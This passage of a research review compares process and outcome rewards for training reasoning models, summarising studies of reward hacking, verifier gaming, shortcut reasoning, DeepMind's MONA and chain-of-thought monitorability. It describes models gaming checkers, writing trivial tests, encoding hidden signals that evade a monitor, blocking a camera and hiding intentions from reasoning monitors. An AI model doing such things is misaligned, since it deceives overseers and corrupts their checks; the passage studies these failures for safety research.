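Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures average relative gains, so a rise from 6.67% to 10% on AIME counts as 50%. The average score over six benchmarks rose by about 3.0 percentage points for the small policy and 1.6 for the large one. A corrected version of GRPO without a PRM accounted for more than half of the small policy's gain. Surprisingly, training the large policy on the product of PRM scores did almost as well as training it on the checker. The large policy's runs updated only a small set of added weights,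 which may have kept it from changing enough to exploit the PRM.

To test for reward hacking, the researchers trained on hard problems with the Qwen PRM and then scored the results with Math-Shepherd, which they had not used in training.

| Training reward | Qwen PRM score | Math-Shepherd score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of PRM scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

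The product method raised scores from the PRM used in training, but the other PRM scored its solutions near zero. A gap like this is a useful warning sign when there are no known answers to check against. Agrawal and colleagues also take VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score as a sign of better reasoning. This is weak evidence, because Math-Shepherd locates errors poorly and the two policies got equally few answers right.

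VeriGate's gate leaves two weaknesses. First, it relies on the PRM only for problems where every sample fails, and the study's plots show that the PRM's scores match correctness less well on harder problems. Second, it sums step scores, so padding a solution with extra steps can raise its reward. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a policy can't gain by shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group together, but padding changes one solution at a time. Suppose two failed solutions have two steps and four steps, all scored 0.9. The summed rewards are 1.8 and 0.9 for the short one, and 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9 for the long one. After normalisation, the first step of the long solution has an advantage of +1.72 and the first step of the short one has −0.16, so the longer failure is still favoured, as it is with plain sums. The gate limits the harm because the checker replaces the PRM as soon as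 one sample succeeds.

Posterior-GRPO, a method for programming tasks covered in the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, does the reverse and rewards the reasoning only if the code runs successfully. The policy then gets no reward for impressive reasoning when its program fails, but the PRM can't help with problems that the policy never solves. A third defence is to keep retraining the PRM on the policy's latest solutions, as PRIME does with outcome labels, but this also needs a working checker.

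### Answer checkers and tests can be gamed too

All these defences depend on a sound checker. One of Cheng and colleagues' runs failed because the checker was unsound. They had doubled the weight of the process rewards, and at step 361 the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that the checker marked as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving such responses a reward of 0 hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

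*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) documents a clearer case. Its tasks ask a model to find a general rule behind a set of examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker applies the submitted rule to the examples and accepts it if every train gets the right direction. Models trained with checkable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, often listed each train's direction instead of looking for a rule. The list passes the check but would be useless for a new train. Helff and colleagues didn't find this shortcut in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which weren't trained with such rewards. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the training caused the behaviour.

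Tests for programs leave similar gaps. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that had to write kernels, the low-level routines that run on graphics processors. The models passed the tests by calling ready-made functions from PyTorch, a standard programming library, instead of writing the kernels.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that checkers and learned reward models both reduce a complicated goal to a simple score, so very different behaviour can earn the same reward. That is true, but the two differ in how easily a developer can find and fix the resulting errors.

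A PRM gives a score to any text, and nobody can list in advance the texts it overrates, whereas a fault in a checker usually has a definite cause, such as a missing test. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) looks for these faults before training by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd inputs to see which ones it wrongly accepts. Typical faults include running only the tests the model can see and treating printed output as proof that the code works. Developers can also repair a checker during a project, as happened in experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for software agents. An agent learned to submit complicated strings of code that led a language model inside the checker to accept failed attempts, and adding a style check stopped this.

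However, gaming a checker is harder to notice than gaming a PRM. In the PRM experiments, a checker measured accuracy, so the researchers could see it stall or fall as the reward rose. If the policy games the checker, the measured accuracy rises, and the problem can be found only by using a different test or having a person read the solutions.

The risk also depends on the task. A policy has little to exploit in a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer, because it has to produce that number. A program, however, can pass every test and still do the wrong thing in cases the tests don't cover. For mathematics with known answers, the evidence favours using the checker as the main reward and keeping any PRM reward bounded or gated. Where most problems have no known answer, a developer can collect answers for a few hundred. Cheng and colleagues had answers for only 800 problems in their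 combined runs, which was enough to keep training with the minimum about as stable as training on the checker alone.

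## Do outcome rewards teach unsound reasoning?

An answer checker rewards the pencil solution, which has two false lines, as much as a sound solution. A policy trained on this reward could therefore produce more correct final answers while its reasoning gets worse.

A simple calculation shows when to expect this. Suppose a policy chooses among three kinds of solution to a problem: sound ones with the right answer (probability $p$), unsound ones with the right answer (probability $q$), and wrong ones. Suppose also that each kind has its own weight $\theta_i$ and a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. Training on the final answer alone then changes the weights of the two successful kinds in proportion to

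$$p\,(1-p-q) \quad \text{and} \quad q\,(1-p-q).$$

If $p$ is 0.4 and $q$ is 0.1, the weight for sound solutions rises by 0.20 times the learning rate and the weight for unsound solutions by 0.05 times, so sound solutions become more likely relative to unsound ones. Swapping the two probabilities reverses the result. Real policies share parameters between solutions, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the starting probabilities matter as well as the reward.

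### Trace errors on school mathematics

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind studied the effect of outcome rewards on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured the share of test problems with a wrong answer, called final-answer error. People also checked what share of the solutions with right answers contained a mistake in the reasoning, called a trace error.

The researchers first fine-tuned some policies on GSM8K's human-written solutions. They count this as process supervision because the solutions show the policy every step. The other policies started with only five worked examples in the prompt. To train a policy on final answers, the researchers sampled 96 solutions per problem, kept those with correct final answers, fine-tuned the policy on them, and repeated this up to five times. They also tried using an ORM or a PRM to choose the solutions for fine-tuning. At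 test time, they used majority voting or a reward model to choose among 96 samples.

| Starting point | Further training on | Chosen by | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Right answers | Voting | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | – | Voting | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Five examples | Right answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | – | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
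| Human solutions | – | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| Human solutions | Right answers | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |
| Five examples | ORM scores | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions | ORM scores | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions | PRM scores | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

The final-answer errors are close. For example, the error was 14.8% when the ORM chose the solutions and 14.1% when the PRM did. Trace errors differ much more. The policy trained on answers without human solutions had a trace error of 12.4%, even after an ORM picked its best solutions. Using a learned ORM as the reward lowered this to 5.5%, and reinforcement learning with the PRM gave 3.8%.

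Uesato and colleagues conclude that every model trained directly on final answers had a high trace error, 12.4% at best. But in their table, a policy trained on human solutions and then on right answers had a trace error of 3.7%, almost the same as the 3.8% with PRM rewards. The policy with 12.4% started from five examples instead, so the gap between 12.4% and 3.8% reflects a different starting point as well as a different reward. No run trained the five-example policy on PRM scores. The experiment is better evidence for starting with human solutions than for rewarding each step.

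In one example of an unsound solution, the policy must find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice per outing. It correctly gets 6 masks a day, then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day". This wording is nonsense, but the policy still correctly multiplies 6 by 2 and answers 12. The researchers say they picked this example because it was bad.

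### How reliable the human judgements are

The PRM's training set was small, with 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, so the researchers started the PRM from the ORM's weights. To measure trace error, they had two people check each of ten models' solutions to 200 problems, looking only at solutions with the right final answer. The lower end of each range in the table counts solutions that both people rejected, and the upper end counts those that at least one rejected.

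The two raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but they would often have agreed by chance because most solutions were fine. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. For the model with the lowest trace error, the two raters never rejected the same solution. Counting only errors that both raters saw also removes one of the main findings, the improvement in trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. The policy trained on right answers then has a trace error of 2.1%, and the one trained on ORM scores has 2.6%. Human solutions still have an advantage under this stricter count, with a trace error of 0.6% against 2.1% when an ORM chose the answers.

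Unsound steps also made it harder to know when to trust an answer. When Uesato and colleagues let the system skip the 30% of problems on which its reward model was least confident, final-answer error fell by a factor of five for the policy fine-tuned on human solutions, but only by a factor of three for the one trained on answers alone. But on unfamiliar pre-algebra problems, all the methods got 63% to 68% wrong, and neither kind of supervision had a clear advantage.

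### Why the ORM agreed with the step labels

The ORM's predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time but matched outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. This is partly because outcome labels grade every step by the final answer. If a policy writes 3 × 8 = 24 and then 24 − 6 = 16, both steps are labeled "incorrect". When the ORM scores the first step, its input doesn't include the later mistake, so its best prediction is "correct", which matches the human step label and contradicts the outcome label.

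But the pattern also held at the last step, where the two labels differ only if a solution reaches the right answer despite an error in its reasoning. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the ORM can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer itself. Such solutions are probably too rare on GSM8K to teach the ORM to accept bad steps. The researchers warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

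This could explain how an ORM trained only on answers might reward sound reasoning better than the answers themselves do. The policy trained for at most five rounds by imitating solutions the ORM had chosen, so it had less opportunity to exploit the ORM than in the reward-hacking experiments.

### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

Reinforcement learning with answer checkers has since replaced this kind of repeated imitation. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how such training affects two properties of Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning on 40 puzzle and calculation tasks.

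The first is whether the model uses its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and force the model to answer. If $p_k$ is the probability it then gives to its final answer, the score is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two probabilities are. A score near 0 means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason. The second property is sufficiency. A stronger model reads the reasoning, with the answer deleted, and predicts the answer once with the question and once without it. The reasoning passes if both predictions agree.

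During training, the first score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up very low, a policy trained to answer immediately did about as well as one trained to reason, so the written steps contributed little to accuracy. In one matrix task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Tasks with high initial scores tended to keep them. Initial and final values correlated at 0.40 for the first score and 0.62 for sufficiency. This fits the idea that outcome training reinforces the way a policy already reaches its answers.

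To repair the reasoning on eight of the worst tasks, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Sufficiency rose to about 0.65 with 64 examples but fell below 0.1 without any. Adding either score to the answer reward also improved both properties without lowering accuracy, and it required no such examples.

These scores don't measure whether steps are correct. A model can depend heavily on a false step, and a sound solution can fail the sufficiency test by leaving out a number given in the question. The experiment used small models on artificial tasks, and the scores rose or held steady about as often as they fell.

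### Guessing and checking on science questions

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for unsound reasoning behind correct answers in much stronger models. The paper calls a solution "hacked" if it replaces the reasoning a problem is meant to test with a search, a guess or a remembered result, and then at most checks that the answer fits. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt from its percentage of metal. The model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the percentage matched and never tested the other candidates.

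The researchers collected 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Three language models decided by majority vote whether each solution took a shortcut, without seeing the reference answer. No model judged its own work. To test these judges, specialists with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, one specialist per solution. The judges agreed with the specialists 75% of the time, missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate solutions.

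| Model | Right answers (%) | Share of right answers reached by a shortcut (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 |

Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. These figures include solutions with wrong answers. Most shortcuts were guessed formulas in physics and guessed answers in chemistry.

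Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because, in the specialists' sample, the judges missed more shortcuts than they wrongly reported. About 35% of the solutions in that sample were shortcuts. With the same error rates, the judges would report too many shortcuts if the true rate were below about 30%, and at 10% they would report 21%. The sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so false alarms may be rarer elsewhere, and a correction applied to an earlier judge raised the estimates. Still, the figures for the best models could be too high.

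A shortcut can also be sound. In the paper's main mathematical example, the task is to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model takes the sixth root, tests nearby numbers and finds six primes with that product. This is a hack by the judges' standard, but the check proves the answer because a number has only one prime factorisation. Solutions without shortcuts can still contain wrong steps. When Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on solutions with correct answers, it flagged 85% of those with shortcuts and 53% of those without.

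The strictest instruction not to take shortcuts, which let models give up instead, lowered the accuracy of three strong models from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of problems they solved without a shortcut fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, but the instruction also made the models abandon some problems they could have solved properly.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning on final answers causes this behaviour, though they trained no models to test this. A guess that is sometimes right earns more on average than giving up, which always earns 0. DeepSeekMath-V2 instead gives its prover a small reward for admitting that a proof failed. Some of Ren and colleagues' results fit the conjecture poorly. GPT-4.1, a chat model rather than a reasoning model, had the highest rate. Across successive versions, the rate fell from 49.5%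 to 37.0% for GPT and from 20.7% to 13.4% for Gemini. Claude Opus fell from 50.3% to 20.4%, then rose to 35.2% with version 4.8. If outcome training were the main cause, one would expect newer reasoning models to take more shortcuts.

### Olympiad proofs

Proofs are a harsher test because a guessed answer earns little credit. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had former olympiad contestants and team candidates grade proofs by eleven reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, for which AIME is a qualifying round. Each of the six problems was worth 7 points, and every model tried each problem four times.

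The best model, a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, o3 got 9.1 and o4-mini got 8.0. The other seven scored 2.0 or less, including the original R1, which had scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Their most common error was faulty logic, and some dismissed essential steps as trivial or assumed that a pattern in a few small cases would always hold.

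Petrov and colleagues trace some of these habits to training on final answers. For example, QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the conditions of one problem, then boxed only the number 2 as its final answer. Training that rewards a boxed answer could well produce this mistake. The low overall scores are weaker evidence of training's effect, because proofs are harder than numerical answers and the study didn't include a comparison model trained on proofs.

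A year later the results were very different. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad. A panel of language models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. The human review matters because language models are still unreliable graders of hard proofs. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 graded 48 olympiad proofs that all contained critical errors and accepted 7 of them. Showing it a correct solution didn't fix this.

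Some of the old faults remain on harder material. *Beyond Benchmarks* also finds that models often claim to have proved statements from research papers that had been altered to make them false. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems and had 30 specialists referee the proofs without knowing which system had written them. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the problems, and one proof used a new approach that impressed the referees. But the referees repeatedly found that the systems had worked out routine parts in detail and skipped the hardest step, sometimes citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result.

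### Do better models reason better anyway?

One reply is that unsound reasoning is mainly a sign of a weak model, so further outcome training will remove it. When a problem has many steps and an answer that is hard to guess, a false step usually leads to a wrong answer, which the checker penalises. Yu and colleagues' results partly support this. Sufficiency improved most on the tasks where accuracy did, and both of their scores rose reliably where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

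Differences in ability alone can also produce the pattern that Ren and colleagues found. Suppose a policy guesses whenever it can't derive an answer, and one guess in five is right. If it can derive 90% of the answers, guesses make up 2% of its right answers. If it can derive only 30%, they make up 32%. Guessing therefore looks negligible on easy problems and serious on hard ones, and a better policy seems less prone to guessing even though it still guesses whenever it can't derive an answer. So progress on one benchmark doesn't remove the problem for questions at the limit of a model's ability, where users are least able to check the reasoning.

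The improvement in proofs may not come from outcome training, so it supports the reply less than it seems to. DeepSeek reached gold-medal level after it began rewarding proofs for their reasoning, and OpenAI has not published what it rewarded in training GPT-5.5. Comparing models from 2025 and 2026 can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of model size, data and other changes.

Separating them would require training copies of one capable policy with the same reinforcement learning method, problems and compute, rewarding some copies for answers and others for steps. Each reward would have to be tried with and without worked solutions at the start, the combination missing from the 2022 study. Specialists who didn't know which policy wrote each solution would then grade the steps of solutions with correct answers. They would compare policies at equal accuracy and separate problems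 with easily guessed answers from the rest. The 2026 experiment on GSM8K in which process rewards produced more valid steps is a small version of this, but its policy had only half a billion parameters.

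## Is rewarding the reasoning safer?

A shortcut on a chemistry question does little harm, but in a system that manages money or runs software, rewarding only outcomes could reinforce ways of scoring well that the developers would never have allowed. Rewarding the steps might remove the incentive to find them, and some researchers favoured process supervision for this reason before OpenAI showed that it could improve accuracy.

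### The argument from 2022

Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), a post for Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. They place AI systems on a spectrum from optimising the whole system for its final results to dividing the task into parts that people understand and supervising each part. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope in the second way, because its deployment followed a well-understood plan rather than because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

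The safety argument starts from the fact that outcome measures are proxies. A developer can't write a rule against every side effect that people would object to if they understood it, so training uses something measurable, such as profit or user ratings. If tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution raises the measurement more easily than doing the job does, a capable enough system will eventually do that. A system rewarded only for steps that people understand and approve of gains nothing from the tampering. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction". They add that process supervision works for tasks such as long-range policy advice, where the outcome arrives too late to train on.

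Ought admits that training a whole system end to end can almost always improve any single metric, and that end-to-end systems outperformed structured ones in vision and language. One reader commented that whoever ran a process-based system would face strong pressure to optimise it for outcomes anyway. Another thought Ought might do better to use limited human supervision to specify the outcome more carefully.

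The argument also applies less well to PRMs than to Ought's own proposal to train separate components on separate sub-tasks. A PRM scores the text written by one large network, whose internal computation nobody has divided into parts with known roles. Rewarding the written steps makes the system safer only to the extent that the network actually uses those steps to reach its answer.

### The negative alignment tax

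Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer", citing Ought's post. They also claim that it has a negative alignment tax, because their PRM outperformed their ORM. An alignment tax is the performance that a developer gives up by choosing a safer method, and it discourages adoption because companies want to release their most capable model.

Their data support only the performance half of this claim, and only for selecting solutions in mathematics. The safety half depends on the argument from 2022, because they didn't train a policy on the scores. The results also don't show what the tax would be in reinforcement learning, where step rewards have sped up some training runs and ruined others.

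### Approval in advance and scoring in hindsight

Stuhlmüller and Byun describe two versions of an AI adviser for business decisions. One learns from the returns that followed each trade, product launch or hire. The other learns to imitate decisions that looked good beforehand to a supervisor who examined them with the help of AI tools. Either method can score each decision separately, so both could count as process rewards. But the first would reward fraud that raised profits and escaped notice, while the second would reward fraud only if the supervisor approved of it or failed to recognise it.

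Most methods that score steps without human labels, including rollout labels, progress rewards and implicit PRMs, derive a step's score from how solutions turned out. They may be good for credit assignment, but they inherit any flaws in the outcome measure, and the argument that rewarding reasoning is safer doesn't apply to them.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned approval in advance into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). A "step" in MONA is a whole action, such as a turn in a dialogue, rather than a line of reasoning. After each step, the system receives a reward or a response from its environment.

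The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a plan whose steps are jointly necessary but wouldn't work alone. Step rewards don't prevent this by themselves, because ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise its own reward plus all the later ones:

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

An early action can therefore earn credit for making a later reward easier to get. MONA instead maximises

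$$r_i^I + r_i^A,$$

where $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The model takes an action.
2. The overseer scores it without seeing what it leads to.
3. The training program updates that action using only its own score.
4. The model takes its next action, whose reward has no effect on the update for the first.

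The optimisation is short-sighted, so any long-term planning has to come from the overseer's approval.

The first test environment shows the difference. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program that had to pass them. A second language model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not how well the ten tests covered the problem. One problem was to decide whether a triangle is isosceles. If the right answer to all ten tests is "True", a program that always returns "True" will pass. The numbers below are invented, except that the test-writing score counts a tenth as much as the program's score, as it did in the experiment.

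| Tests | Weighted reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| All with the same answer | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training gives the model an incentive to write useless tests, while MONA gives it no incentive either way. In the experiment, the model trained the ordinary way learned to write easy tests. It earned more of the measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. Both methods used the same rewards. Nothing in MONA's reward favoured varied tests, so the MONA model's habit of writing them presumably came from its earlier training.

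In the second environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Its rewrites described the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's accuracy fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change hardly affected it.

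The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals between steps, but not that the monitor's penalty caused them. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results looked much the same. They think the model already tended not to mention it.

The third environment was a small grid in which a program was supposed to push only one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a block go in, so a program that blocked the camera's view could push in two blocks and score for both. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, and the MONA version didn't. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the program had to look further ahead to do the task well, but at some planning horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

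The researchers chose these environments because the hacks were available, and the two with language models had only two steps. In a fourth environment, the researchers expected bidders in repeated auctions to collude under ordinary training. The bidders tried colluding but settled on honest competition, as they did with MONA, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent. The experiments show that MONA can work, but not how often it would be needed.

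### Why approval can't come from rollouts

The result most relevant to PRMs comes from a variation on the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues gave the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the score of its decision as the approval, instead of asking a language model for a rating. Training was still short-sighted, but the hidden use of nationality returned. The frozen model responded to the summary's tone, so summaries that conveyed nationality through tone earned more approval.

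Rollout labels essentially score a step by what happens after it, and the MONA paper lists Math-Shepherd among the methods that MONA's approval can't use. The overseer may predict an action's results but must not be told them. Farquhar and colleagues think it is usually most practical for the overseer to estimate how useful an action is without seeing how the model would continue. A stricter overseer would approve only actions that would help with the overseer's own plan. At the other extreme, if the overseer plays out every action in the real environment and scores the result, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

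### What MONA costs

MONA will almost always get less of the measured reward than ordinary training, since it doesn't optimise the total reward over all steps. This is an advantage when the reward is faulty, as in these tests, but a disadvantage when the reward is correct. For example, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved that move, so MONA would have had great difficulty learning it.

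In theory the loss can be small. If the approval equals the value of each action under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, and if it equals the value under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. But the overseer has to estimate those values without watching the outcomes, which is hardest for the tasks where AI would be most useful. Farquhar and colleagues didn't measure the loss on a realistic task. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and fix, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones. That was before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

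MONA also doesn't stop a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could copy each test's expected output into its program. A model could also flatter or mislead the overseer to win approval. Developers can make the steps smaller, but they must know how much harm a single step could do.

### When the reasoning itself earns the reward

The rewards discussed so far were for actions, whereas a PRM usually scores the chain of thought. A policy can raise that score by reasoning better or by writing reasoning that looks better while something else determines its answer. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalising models for bad intentions in their reasoning mostly makes them hide those intentions rather than stop misbehaving.

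Developers increasingly read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can use a model's reasoning and actions to detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from several leading AI companies, warn that monitorability may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

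A PRM for mathematics may do less damage than a penalty for bad intentions, because a policy that can't solve a problem without writing out the calculation can't easily replace it with text that scores better. This protection weakens as models solve more problems without writing out the steps. It also depends on how well models can control what they write. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study from March 2026 in which most models followed instructions about the content of their reasoning less than 10% of the time, and training with checkable rewards made them worse at it. In November, however, OpenAI researchers reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) that reinforcement learning can increase this control, and they expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning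 as they become more intelligent.

A test of OpenAI's latest models suggests the same. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test doesn't measure how often a model disguises its reasoning without being asked. Still, a developer can't assume that reasoning will remain informative just because no reward has ever depended on it.

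### OpenAI's rule for graders

In 2023, OpenAI made the best-known case for rewarding each step of a model's reasoning. But in September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models, and one of them is that the automated graders that score each attempt during training should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. This is meant to avoid teaching models to evade monitors that read their reasoning.

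Following the rule has proved difficult. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how graders had access to the chains of thought in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models, including Mythos and Opus 4.6. OpenAI was less worried about these incidents after investigating, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough such pressure would make the reasoning less informative. A small amount of accidental grading may therefore do little harm, but that isn't evidence that a PRM could safely score every line throughout training.

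### Grading the submitted work

Much of the disagreement disappears if the model reasons privately and then submits a separate solution. A grader can check every line of the submission, while a monitor reads the private reasoning without its findings affecting the reward. A verifier like DeepSeekMath-V2's could grade the submitted proof, and MONA's overseer could approve an action without seeing the reasoning behind it. R1's helpfulness reward already ignored the reasoning, but its safety reward did not, and in OpenAI's view ignoring the reasoning matters most for the safety reward.

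This arrangement loses some of the expected benefits of process rewards. A submitted solution can be sound in every line without showing how the model found the answer. If the private reasoning runs to thousands of tokens, scoring the submission also does little to identify which of those tokens helped, so the credit-assignment problem returns. Rewarding the private reasoning directly, as ReasonFlux-PRM does, would help, but it would go against OpenAI's guideline. The separation may also be incomplete, because the same network writes both texts, and training it to write a more presentable submission could change how it reasons in private.

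The two views conflict when the only sign of a harmful plan is in the model's private reasoning. Ought's argument favors using the reward to discourage the plan before it succeeds, while OpenAI's favors leaving the reward unchanged, because a penalty might teach the model to hide the plan rather than abandon it. A developer can still stop the training run, or fix the task so that the plan no longer earns reward, without making the monitor's output part of the reward.

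## Do step rewards help in long tasks with tools?

An agent is a language model that works over many turns, each time calling a tool or making a move and then reading the result. OpenAI's guideline keeps graders away from a model's private reasoning, but a reward model can score an agent's actions without seeing that reasoning. The credit-assignment argument for step rewards should be strongest for agents, because if an agent fails after fifty actions, an outcome reward penalises all fifty equally.

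Successes are also rare early in training. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on household tasks that it solved only 7.6% of the time before training. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and on 14 of 16 shopping tasks. With GRPO, a model learns almost nothing about a task when all its attempts fail.

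### What a step is for an agent

A step is usually one turn, meaning an action and its result. The result makes some steps easier to judge than a line of mathematics. If an agent tries to open a fridge and the game returns "Nothing happens", the step was useless. A program can also check a calculation by redoing it. *AdaPRA* (2026) describes DataPRM, a verifier for data-analysis agents that writes and runs code to check each step, then scores the step 1, 0.5 or 0. Each call takes a median of 126 seconds for a median of ten steps.

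Other steps can be judged only later. An agent looking for a cup may sensibly open a cabinet that turns out to be empty. A search may bring up a name that seems irrelevant until a second search connects it to the question. Agents also recover from many mistakes. For example, a badly formatted tool call often wastes only one turn. The labels therefore usually measure progress toward the goal instead of strict correctness.

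### Choosing among attempts in ToolComp

Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI compared PRMs with ORMs on tool use in *ToolComp*. The benchmark has 485 questions that require a chain of calls to tools such as web search, a calculator and Python. A language model proposed a plan and then one step at a time. People marked each part of a step correct if it was a reasonable action toward the answer, and rewrote it if it wasn't. The model then continued from the corrected version, so the labels continue past the first mistake, unlike those in PRM800K. This produced 1,731 step labels.

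The researchers used those labels to test how well language models judge steps. To train the reward models, they had GPT-4o, instead of the annotators, label steps written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They started with 75,000 generated questions, kept those on which four language models gave the same answer, and ended up with 10,342 labelled attempts. The filter removes ambiguous questions, but probably many hard ones too.

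Each reward model then picked one of 30 attempts at every ToolComp question. On attempts by the original Llama model, the PRM picked a correct answer 42.65% of the time and the ORM 23.89%. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the corrected attempts, the PRM reached 60.25%, about 11 points ahead of the ORM. The abstract gives these leads as 19% and 11%, but they are percentage points. The PRM's advantage was largest on questions that needed nine to twelve steps, although there were only 62 of those.

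These leads depend heavily on how the researchers combined the step scores. They used the highest step score in each attempt, whereas work on mathematics often uses the lowest score or the product of all the scores.

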